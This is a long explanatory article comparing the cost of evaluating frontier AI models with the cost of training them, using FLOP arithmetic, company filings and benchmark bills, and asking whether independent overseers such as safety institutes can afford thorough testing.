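# Does evaluating frontier AI models cost far less than training them?

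## What does it cost to train a frontier model, and what counts as evaluating one?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies take months to build these models, using large teams and data centres full of specialised chips. The companies test their models, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent organisations such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Evaluation is any work done to find out what a model can do, tends to do, or would do under pressure.

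Testing and training both require computing power, skilled people and sometimes specialist materials. Their relative cost matters most to an overseer, meaning a regulator, public institute or independent body that checks a developer's models. A fairly modest public body can test models properly if testing costs a thousandth of what training does. But if thorough testing costs nearly as much as training, the overseer needs resource parity (computing and staff comparable to the developer's), which is much more to ask a government to fund.

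The ratio of evaluation cost to training cost depends on what each includes. Evaluation can mean anything from an automated test that takes an afternoon to a laboratory trial with paid volunteers. Training cost can cover a single training run, a year of research, or everything a company spends.

### How developers build a model

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the number of tokens they use, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A model's parameters are a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions long. Given some tokens, the model uses its parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every token that might come next.

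Pretraining is the long first stage of setting the model's parameters. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens of text and code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct next tokens slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of data or tasks. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts, which uses the chips in much the same way as testing does.

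The final training run is the computation that produces one released model, including both pretraining and post-training. Developers use most of their research compute to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data (text that models write for other models to train on), and train models they never release. Development compute is the total used for this work and for final training runs.

A finished model can answer a question, or it can act as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal. The software that gives the model these tools, along with memory and instructions, is called a scaffold.

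### Five kinds of evaluation

The fixed-question benchmark is the simplest kind of evaluation. Testers give a model a set of questions, from a few dozen to many thousands, and compare its answers with a key. Nearly all the cost comes from the tokens in the questions, the answers and, for models that reason at length before answering, the reasoning.

Agent tests give the model a job instead of a question. Testers build a contained computer environment, set a goal (repair this program, break into this deliberately weak server) and let the agent work until it succeeds, gives up or exhausts its token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt, or run. At every step the model processes the record of its earlier steps again, unless the software stores and reuses that work, so a long run can use far more tokens than any exam question. Testers often sum up an agent's ability as a time horizon,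 the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The direct way to get those human times is to pay skilled people to do the tasks against the clock.

A low score on either kind of test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out, perhaps because they used a clumsy prompt or because the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Testers use elicitation to try to rule out the second explanation. The methods range from better prompts, to improved scaffolds and larger token budgets, to fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour being tested, which is itself a small amount of training.

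Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split the model's internal activity into many features they can interpret separately. This work requires enough computing power to train the second network and access to the original model's parameters, which developers of closed models guard closely.

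Some evaluations need people as subjects. A transcript alone is weak evidence of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, because that depends on what the novice manages to do with it. Researchers therefore recruit participants, give the model to some of them at random and compare how far the two groups get, sometimes in a real laboratory. Other evaluations rely on specialists to attack a model's safeguards by hand. In both kinds, computing is a minor expense, and most of the money goes on wages, laboratory space and supplies.

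### The arithmetic of testing against training

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most of what follows relies on two approximations, in which N is the number of parameters in a model and D is the number of tokens in its training data.

When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Running the model therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token, and this holds both for tokens that go in and for tokens that come out. Training includes that same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward one: how the error depends on the signals passing between layers, and how it depends on the parameters. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per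 token, and so

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Suppose testers then run the finished model on T tokens. Their compute is about 2 × N × T. Divide this by the training compute, and N drops out:

testing ÷ training ≈ (2 × N × T) ÷ (6 × N × D) = T ÷ 3D.

The ratio of testing compute to training compute depends only on the number of tokens used for each. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as testing. If a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens and testers use 10 billion, the ratio is therefore 10 billion divided by 60 trillion, or roughly 0.02%. Ten billion tokens would cover 10,000 agent runs of a million tokens each, but only 100 runs of 100 million. Testers would need 600 billion tokens to use 1% of the training compute, and 60 trillion to equal it.

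The approximation can understate or overstate evaluation's share of training compute. The figure of 2N leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more work per token as the text gets longer, so the formula understates the compute that long agent runs use. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those models N means the active parameters, and it still cancels because it appears in both the evaluation and training figures. Reinforcement learning adds training compute that the 20 trillion pretraining tokens don't include. Each token the model generates during that stage takes 2N operations, and training on that token takes another 6N, so evaluation's true share of the final run is smaller than 0.02%. The share is larger if testers repeat the exercise on successive versions of a model, reaching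 about 0.17% after ten rounds.

Some evaluations don't fit the formula. Fine-tuning for elicitation takes 6N FLOP per token, like any other training, so its ratio to the original run is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by D. With 100 million tokens, the ratio is 0.0005%. The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder depends on the size of the autoencoder as well as the size of the model under study. A FLOP count is close to useless for measuring a trial with human volunteers.

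### From FLOP to dollars

T ÷ 3D compares quantities of arithmetic. Budgets are in dollars, and the exchange rate between the two differs from one workload to another.

For the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

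The bracket gives the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour. Peak speed comes from the chip's specification. For the Nvidia H800, the chip Denain and Wu assume, it is 989 trillion operations a second in the number format most common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic, and it falls when the chip has to wait for data or for other chips. Dividing the total FLOP by the bracket gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the rental price gives the cost. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

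A hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on the same 20 trillion tokens, would take 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to pretrain. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, this is about 27 million chip-hours, or $54 million. The cost falls to $29 million with both assumptions at the cheapest end of their ranges and rises to $135 million with both at the most expensive end. The estimate varies nearly fivefold even though the model's size is known exactly, and outsiders usually don't know the exact size of a closed frontier model.

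Running the same model on 10 billion test tokens takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the training run's utilisation that costs $9,000, which is 0.02% of the training cost, the same ratio as for FLOP. But generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Denain and Wu allow for this when they estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, which involves generating many attempts. They use a utilisation of 5% to 20% for that stage in the main text of their article, but 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 5%, which lies within both ranges, testing costs $45,000, or 0.08% of the training cost. At 1% it costs about $225,000.

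A developer testing its own model pays for the chips, while an outsider using the public service pays the developer's price, which can include a large margin. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve paying customers. Customers therefore paid, on average, nearly seven times the direct cost of serving them. This average covers both subscriptions and metered use, so it is only a rough guide to the mark-up on any particular test. Applying it to the example raises the cost of the evaluation from $45,000 to about $300,000, or 0.6% of the $54 million training run. Poor utilisation and commercial pricing together make the ratio of evaluation cost to training cost about 34 times larger than the ratio based on FLOP alone, but it remains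 below 1%.

Salaries are also a large part of the cost. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. It includes experiments as well as the final training run. Chips, servers and networking made up 47–67% of the total, energy 2–6%, and research staff, including their equity, 29–49%. A comparison of compute alone therefore leaves out roughly a third to a half of development costs. It can leave out a much larger share of evaluation costs. The $45,000 of computing in the example is less than a year's pay for one engineer, and someone has to choose the tests, repair the broken ones and read the transcripts.

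### Final runs against development compute

The $54 million is the cost of one final training run. In public debate, people usually mean this kind of figure by "the cost of training", but it is much less than what a developer spends to produce a model.

Denain and Wu estimated how far the cost of final training runs understates three companies' spending on R&D compute. They compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate of its spending in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had published their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For these two, Denain and Wu counted models released in a period one quarter later than the spending period, reasoning that a developer pays for a model some months before releasing it.

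| Company | Spending period | Development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The $480 million covers all the models that OpenAI released in the window, including GPT-4.5, so any single run cost less. A testing bill divided by OpenAI's spending on development compute is therefore at most a tenth of the same bill divided by the cost of one run.

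Denain and Wu describe the error bars on each company's percentage as wide. They took the FLOP for most models from Epoch's database, converted them to dollars with the formula, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with utilisation and price drawn at random from their ranges. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for every model, because Denain and Wu regard these as conditions of the market and the period, so errors on different models do not average out. For MiniMax, a large part of the estimated training cost is a guess about one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% is an underestimate, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the training costs but could not remove it from the development compute.

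Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, when jobs fail or machines wait while people debug. A dollar of experimentation therefore buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training, and final runs would make up more than 10% of OpenAI's development compute if it were measured in FLOP. The 10% figure calls for some care, but this difference is hardly enough to overturn the finding that final runs are the smaller part. That finding holds for all three companies, in two countries and at sizes that differ by a factor of 35.

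Denain and Wu wondered whether companies that trail the frontier spend relatively less on exploration, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this hypothesis. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use as training data. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

For an overseer, the difference in scale between these developers may matter more than the difference in percentages. If a thorough evaluation cost $10 million regardless of who built the model, it would equal 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024, 7% of what MiniMax spent, and close to a third of MiniMax's spending on its final runs. Testing a smaller model reduces token costs, but not the price of a laboratory trial or a team of security specialists. The claim that testing is far cheaper than training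 is therefore most likely to hold for the largest developers.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A much larger set of accounts has been available since the autumn of 2026. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and on October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A week later it filed an amendment with third-quarter results. The interim figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

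Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. That covers all uses. The company runs its chips as one pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the split by subtracting $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude combined. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily (the company reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September), and outsiders can't tell how much of the $5.93 billion that use accounts for. Spending on training and research alone could therefore be much lower.

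If Anthropic's spending in 2026 was split the way OpenAI's was in 2024, final runs would have taken about $570 million of that half-year sum. The published figures don't confirm that the split was the same.

Tom's Hardware divides Anthropic's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. It does not list testing separately, and testing presumably falls under research and development. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, also gave no total for safety research. The closest figure in the article comes from a blog post in which Anthropic said safety made up 6% of its computing for AI research and development in one sample week in July.

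Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for half a year, which suggests that a developer's own safety computing can cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is several orders of magnitude more than the cost of running 10 billion tokens through a finished model. The estimate is rough because one week is a small sample and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may have nothing to do with AI research. More importantly, safety and evaluation only partly overlap. Much safety research is about training models to behave well, and a good deal of testing, such as checking whether a new version writes better code, is ordinary product development that a company would have no reason to classify as safety. Anthropic's spending on evaluation over that half-year could therefore be higher or lower than $360 million.

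The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went to capacity rented at short notice, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The rise in spending therefore overstates the growth in computing.

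The nine-month total was $18.8 billion, out of operating expenses of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The larger figure is the developer's whole spending, which could also be compared with the cost of testing. It is too broad to call a training cost, because it includes serving customers, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and $2.1 billion for a donation programme. But it is the right comparison when asking whether an overseer could match a developer as an institution, because a developer can move money, chips and people from one purpose to another. OpenAI's costs for the whole of 2025 were similar, at $34 billion. That figure is second-hand. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, takes it from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified.

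The hypothetical $10 million evaluation equals about 2% of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, 0.2% of what it spent on development compute that year, and 0.03% of everything it spent in 2025. The share varies by a factor of about 70 depending on the measure, though the measures don't all cover the same year.

Staff numbers give a cruder comparison. The Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, up about 170% in a year. That count includes salespeople, lawyers and everyone else, so fewer than 5,300 people build its models. Evaluation organisations employ even fewer people, and their budgets are easier to judge once the price of each kind of test is clear.

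### How fast the training bill grows

Any ratio of evaluation cost to training cost depends on the year, because training costs have been rising quickly. The standard historical estimate comes from Cottier and colleagues in June 2024. They estimated costs for up to 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it was released. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), which means it doubled every nine or ten months. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

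Their main method counts the cost of each run as depreciation on the developer's own chips plus electricity. When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs grew 2.6 times a year, close to the main method's rate, but were about twice as high on average. Honest estimates of the same training run can therefore differ by a factor of two. The Epoch figures for 2024 and 2025 use rental prices, so they are not comparable with the older figures without an adjustment.

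The newest figures come from company accounts and measure one company's spending on computing. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on it in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it spent 4.3 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. The part that Tom's Hardware assigns to training, research and internal use grew faster, from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly a fivefold rise. These figures don't show that the cost of a final training run now grows fivefold each year, because Anthropic was expanding unusually fast, its customers and staff were using more of the chips, and it was paying premium rents in the third quarter.

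Anthropic's signed commitments indicate that its computing bill will keep rising. Rijo reports from the amended filing that the company's purchase contracts and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, total about $895 billion. CNN Chile adds that $69.8 billion of this falls due within the twelve months after September 2026, close to four times what the company spent on computing in the nine months before. An overseer would have to increase its budget at the same pace to keep it at a fixed share of the developer's. If the same tests remained good enough each year, the overseer could keep running them, and their cost would fall as a share of the developer's bill.

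## What does one round of standard tests cost?

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an early attempt to put many language models through the same large set of tests. They ran 30 models on 42 sets of questions, ranging from reading comprehension to disinformation. Testing each commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926 in API fees, which a developer charges for sending text to its model. Those figures appear in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by Avijit Ghosh, Yifan Mai, Georgia Channing and Leshem Choshen of the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes a shared format for test results.

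The range is so wide partly because the cheapest model to test, an OpenAI model for writing code, received a tenth as many queries as the most expensive, AI21's J1-Jumbo, and cost about a seventeenth as much per token. Most of the 30 models processed between 300 and 800 million tokens. By the T ÷ 3D formula, processing 600 million test tokens takes 0.001% of the compute needed to train a model on 20 trillion tokens.

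These costs cover only the final round, not the earlier tests and tuning. Together AI's *Benchmarking language models using the Together Research Computer* reports that the final run of the open models, on idle university chips, took 20,000 of the more than 60,000 GPU-hours used for all tests and tuning. So the first use of a new test suite can take about three times as much computing as the published round.

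Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made even fixed-question tests more expensive. In 2025 Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, spent $2,767 testing OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on seven benchmarks. The same tests cost $109 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that o1 produced 44 million tokens, eight times GPT-4o's 5.5 million. The rest of the gap comes from o1's higher price per token. Artificial Analysis paid about $5,200 to test 12 reasoning models, more than twice what it paid to test over 80 non-reasoning models.

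Tokens have become cheaper since then. The o1 tests cost about $63 per million tokens, while *LongCapHarness* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, at $20 per million output tokens. At that price, the same 44 million tokens would cost $880, but a newer model that used three times as many tokens would cost about as much to test as o1 did.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as agents on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. Their 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Running one agent on a whole benchmark cost an average of $13 for the cheapest benchmark and over $450 for the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that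 doing so would cost about $20,000.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later put the leaderboard's costs at about $46,000. The costs had grown because the leaderboard's team had tested more agents. Ndzomga is a co-author of the leaderboard and added up its published costs, so the total is not an independent reproduction, although the Hugging Face article calls it one.

OpenAI's PaperBench costs more per agent than most of these tests. The agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code itself in up to 12 hours per paper. The Hugging Face article estimates that running o1 costs $400 in API fees per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. With grading and chip rental, the total is about $9,500 for one attempt at each paper.

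### Where the money goes

Most of the cost of running an agent comes from reprocessing text from earlier steps. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of financial work for construction firms, agents attempted 40 tasks five times each, using 9.9 million input tokens and only 0.3 million output tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, this would cost about $46. The provider charges a tenth of the input price for text it has stored from an earlier step, so the cost could fall to around $10 if nearly all the input were stored text.

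Prices also differ widely between models. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

The choice of scaffold can change the cost of a test about as much as the choice of model. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 with one browser scaffold and $171 to test GPT-5 with another, and the two scored within two percentage points of each other. The models also differed, so the scaffold doesn't explain the whole ninefold gap. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it, so an overseer can't assume that the most expensive test brought out the model's best performance.

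Someone also has to mark the answers. Multiple-choice questions need only a key, but PaperBench has 8,316 separate marking criteria, and expert graders took tens of hours per paper in early trials. *PaperBench* (2025) therefore uses another language model as the judge, and compares several candidates with human grades:

| Judge | Cost per paper | Agreement with human grades (1 = perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
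| Random marking | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

Using o1 instead of o3-mini as the judge would raise the cost of grading from $1,320 to $16,600, twice the cost of running the agent, for almost no gain in accuracy. The cost of grading depends mainly on how much there is to grade, so it makes up a larger share of the total when the tested model is cheap to run. In *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer a person's interests, a small Llama model used 54 chip-hours to produce its answers, and the judge used 108 to grade them.

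### Prices with the models of 2026

Testing a 2026 model on one agent benchmark usually costs between tens of dollars and a few thousand. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, at several hundred dollars for a frontier model. SWE-bench Multimodal, a harder benchmark that includes images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

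| Benchmark | Model | Estimated cost | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CFAgentBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | $57 | 40 tasks, five runs each |
| *BABA-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | $770 | 47 tasks, three runs each |
| *EarthVerse* | GPT-5.6 Sol | $2,502 | about 400 runs |
| *EarthVerse* | Claude Fable 5 | $3,272 | about 400 runs |

The *EarthVerse* figures are probably too high because they use a single price for every token, $30 per million for GPT-5.6 Sol, although input tokens are much cheaper than output tokens. If 97% of the tokens were input, as in *CFAgentBench*, the GPT-5.6 Sol run would cost about $370 at the prices in *LongCapHarness*.

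Subscription prices can understate the cost of longer tests. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to an agent, cost about $50 per simulation with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. Its developers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each, and guessed that pay-per-use access might have cost ten times as much.

### Making the tests shorter

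A benchmark with thousands of questions has far more than are needed to rank most models. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score from the choice of questions is about √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a model that gets half of them right, this is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.5 with 10,000. If two models are 20 points apart, 100 questions are nearly always enough to rank them correctly.

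Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, built a shorter version of HELM that tests a model more thoroughly the higher it seems to rank. They test a new model on 20 examples and estimate its rank. If it clearly ranks low, they stop. Otherwise they move up to 50 examples, then 200, then 1,000, and only a contender for first place takes the full test. For seven new models, the estimated ranks were close to those from the full benchmark, and the method cut computation by a factor of 100 or more in many cases and 200 at best. Even the full benchmark ranked the top models unreliably, because neighbouring models often swapped places when the selection of tests changed. Dropping whole subjects made the ranking much less stable than dropping questions within each subject.

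Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, usually dozens or hundreds. Each task needs a long run, and an agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, can't separate a better agent from a worse one. In the statistical model Ndzomga uses, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of solving that task. That product peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is below 0.05 when p is 95%.

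The filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. The Hugging Face article rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times. The agents rank in nearly the same order as on the full test, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). Predictions of the agents' actual scores are much less reliable, especially for scaffolds that weren't used to choose the tasks.

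This is a serious drawback for safety testing. An overseer usually needs to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network, rather than how it ranks. A ranking doesn't show this, because every model on the list might be able to do it, or none. The filter also removes the tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed, but a new model's first success on one of those may be the most important result of the test. Ndzomga accepts that the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute ability and recommends a full run after any large jump in capability.

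Ndzomga replies that full benchmarks also measure absolute ability badly. An earlier review found faulty tasks or grading in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Those faults are a good reason to distrust the scores, but shortening a benchmark doesn't fix them.

Some methods shorten fixed-question tests while preserving scores. One of them, tinyBenchmarks, cuts a general-knowledge exam from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. But that error is too large for measuring rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help on one prompt in a thousand, 100 random prompts have roughly a 10% chance of revealing it, and an overseer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Short tests can still help an overseer choose which models to examine fully, but they don't make the full examination cheaper.

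### Paying for repeats

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because models choose their words partly at random and small early differences can change the rest of the run. Repeated runs show how much of a score is luck. In *CFAgentBench*, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 67% of the tasks on a single run but only 38% on all five runs, and ranking the models by single runs gave a different order from ranking them by consistency. If every attempt had the same independent 67% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 14% of the tasks all five times. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which a single run can't reveal.

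An attacker may need a dangerous ability to work only once. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will usually fail a single test run, but it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts.

Running every combination of task, model and scaffold eight times would raise the cost of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* from $40,000 to about $320,000, according to the Hugging Face article. Divided among the nine models, that is about $4,400 per model for single runs and $36,000 for eight. For a model whose final training run cost $100 million, these amounts are 0.004% and 0.04% of the training cost. The $36,000 is about 0.0007% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024.

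An average over nine models understates the cost of testing the most expensive one. The leaderboard's highest bills for each of seven benchmarks, as listed by Ndzomga, add up to about $7,600. Replacing the highest Online Mind2Web bill with the $20,000 test that Kapoor and colleagues skipped raises the sum to $26,000, and running everything eight times raises it to $208,000. Three attempts at each PaperBench paper, the number OpenAI used, would add $28,500, for a total of about $236,500. That is still less than a quarter of 1% of the $100 million run, though larger token budgets would raise it.

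### When testing costs more than training

*The Well* (2024) seems to contradict these ratios. It is a collection of physics simulations that researchers use to compare designs for small neural networks. To score a design, a researcher trains it from scratch five times on each dataset, each time with a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Each run takes up to 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The collection has 16 datasets, according to the Hugging Face article, so one design needs 5 × 16 = 80 runs. Together they take up to 960 chip-hours and cost up to about $2,400, or 80 times the cost of a single run.

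Evaluation costs so much here because the only way to find out whether a network design is good is to train it and look at the results. An overseer of frontier AI, by contrast, can test a finished model without changing its parameters. Four-fifths of the 80 runs also go to finding the best learning rate, which an AI company would count as part of its development compute.

The same procedure would require training the hypothetical $54 million model 80 times, at a cost of $4.3 billion. The results would help a developer choose between designs, but they wouldn't show what the model already in use can do. Researchers can afford to train the networks in *The Well* repeatedly because they have only 15 to 20 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as the hypothetical model uses for each token.

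Even in physics, evaluation costs more than training only when researchers train a new network for every dataset. *PhysiX* (2025) instead trained one model for 24 hours on eight chips to cover eight of the datasets in *The Well*, then used a single chip for each test.

In some tests of frontier agents, the agent trains other, much smaller models. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, the agent enters 75 past data-science competitions and may spend up to 24 hours on each. According to the Hugging Face article, the whole test costs about $5,500 with o1-preview, including about $2,700 for chips. The time limit caps the chip cost, however much the agent's own model cost to build. The article therefore overgeneralizes when it lists research agents and replication tests among the cases where evaluation can cost more than training. PaperBench, a replication test, costs $9,500, which is more than training a small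 university model but far less than training a frontier model.

### A rounding error for whom?

The same article says that evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train, but that the price of testing shuts out academics, journalists and even government safety institutes. Both can be true because developers and outsiders pay similar bills from very different budgets. Testing six models on PaperBench three times each would cost about $171,000. That is 0.17% of a $100 million training run, but most of the annual computing budget of a university group with, say, $200,000 to spend. A developer testing its own model would also avoid the API mark-up.

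The argument is weaker for safety institutes. The article doesn't give their budgets, and $320,000 would pay for eight repeats of the whole leaderboard on all nine models. A national institute that couldn't afford that would struggle to hire the engineers to run the tests.

Sharing results would help the smaller groups most. Developers, universities and auditors often pay separately for the same tests, then publish little more than a final score. If they released the full record of every run, the next group could spend its money on new tasks or more repeats. An overseer who doubted a developer's results would still have to run some of the tests itself.

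## How fast does the bill grow when agents are tested on long tasks?

Testers usually limit the steps, tokens, time or money an agent can use in each run, to keep the bill down and to treat models alike. Until late 2025 the limit rarely changed the result, because most agents got stuck long before reaching it. The newest agents keep making progress for much longer, so an overseer who wants to know what they can do has to pay for more tokens in each run. The tasks at the edge of their ability are also getting longer.

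### A score depends on the token budget

Suppose an agent solves 20 out of 100 tasks when it may use 1 million tokens on each. It might solve 35 with 10 million tokens per task and 50 with 100 million. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published evidence that the usual limits had become too low for tests of hacking ability. Each ran part of its private collection of cyber tasks on frontier models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's software let the agent condense its record of earlier work so that a long run would still fit within the model's text limit, and Irregular used a similar method. AISI's *Evidence for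 inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

At the 50-million limit, the average run cost AISI around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

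AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points for a 25-fold increase, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens a run.

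Past some point, a tester may gain more from starting fresh runs than from extending an old one. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems worked on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving throughout. At first, a single long run gained more from a larger budget than the cruder method of making many independent attempts and keeping the best, but by the largest budgets it gained less. With the cruder method, the best of ten times as many attempts beats the best of the smaller batch ten times out of eleven.

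A single limit is still good enough for some tests. When scores level off early, METR says in a 2026 note, it is enough to report the raw score at any reasonable budget. When they don't, METR recommends a measure that takes spending into account. Irregular has proposed one such measure, cost per success: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at large ones, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest uses tokens most efficiently. But a tester who stops there will miss abilities that need a larger budget to bring out, and these also matter when the abilities are dangerous.

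### Where extra tokens help

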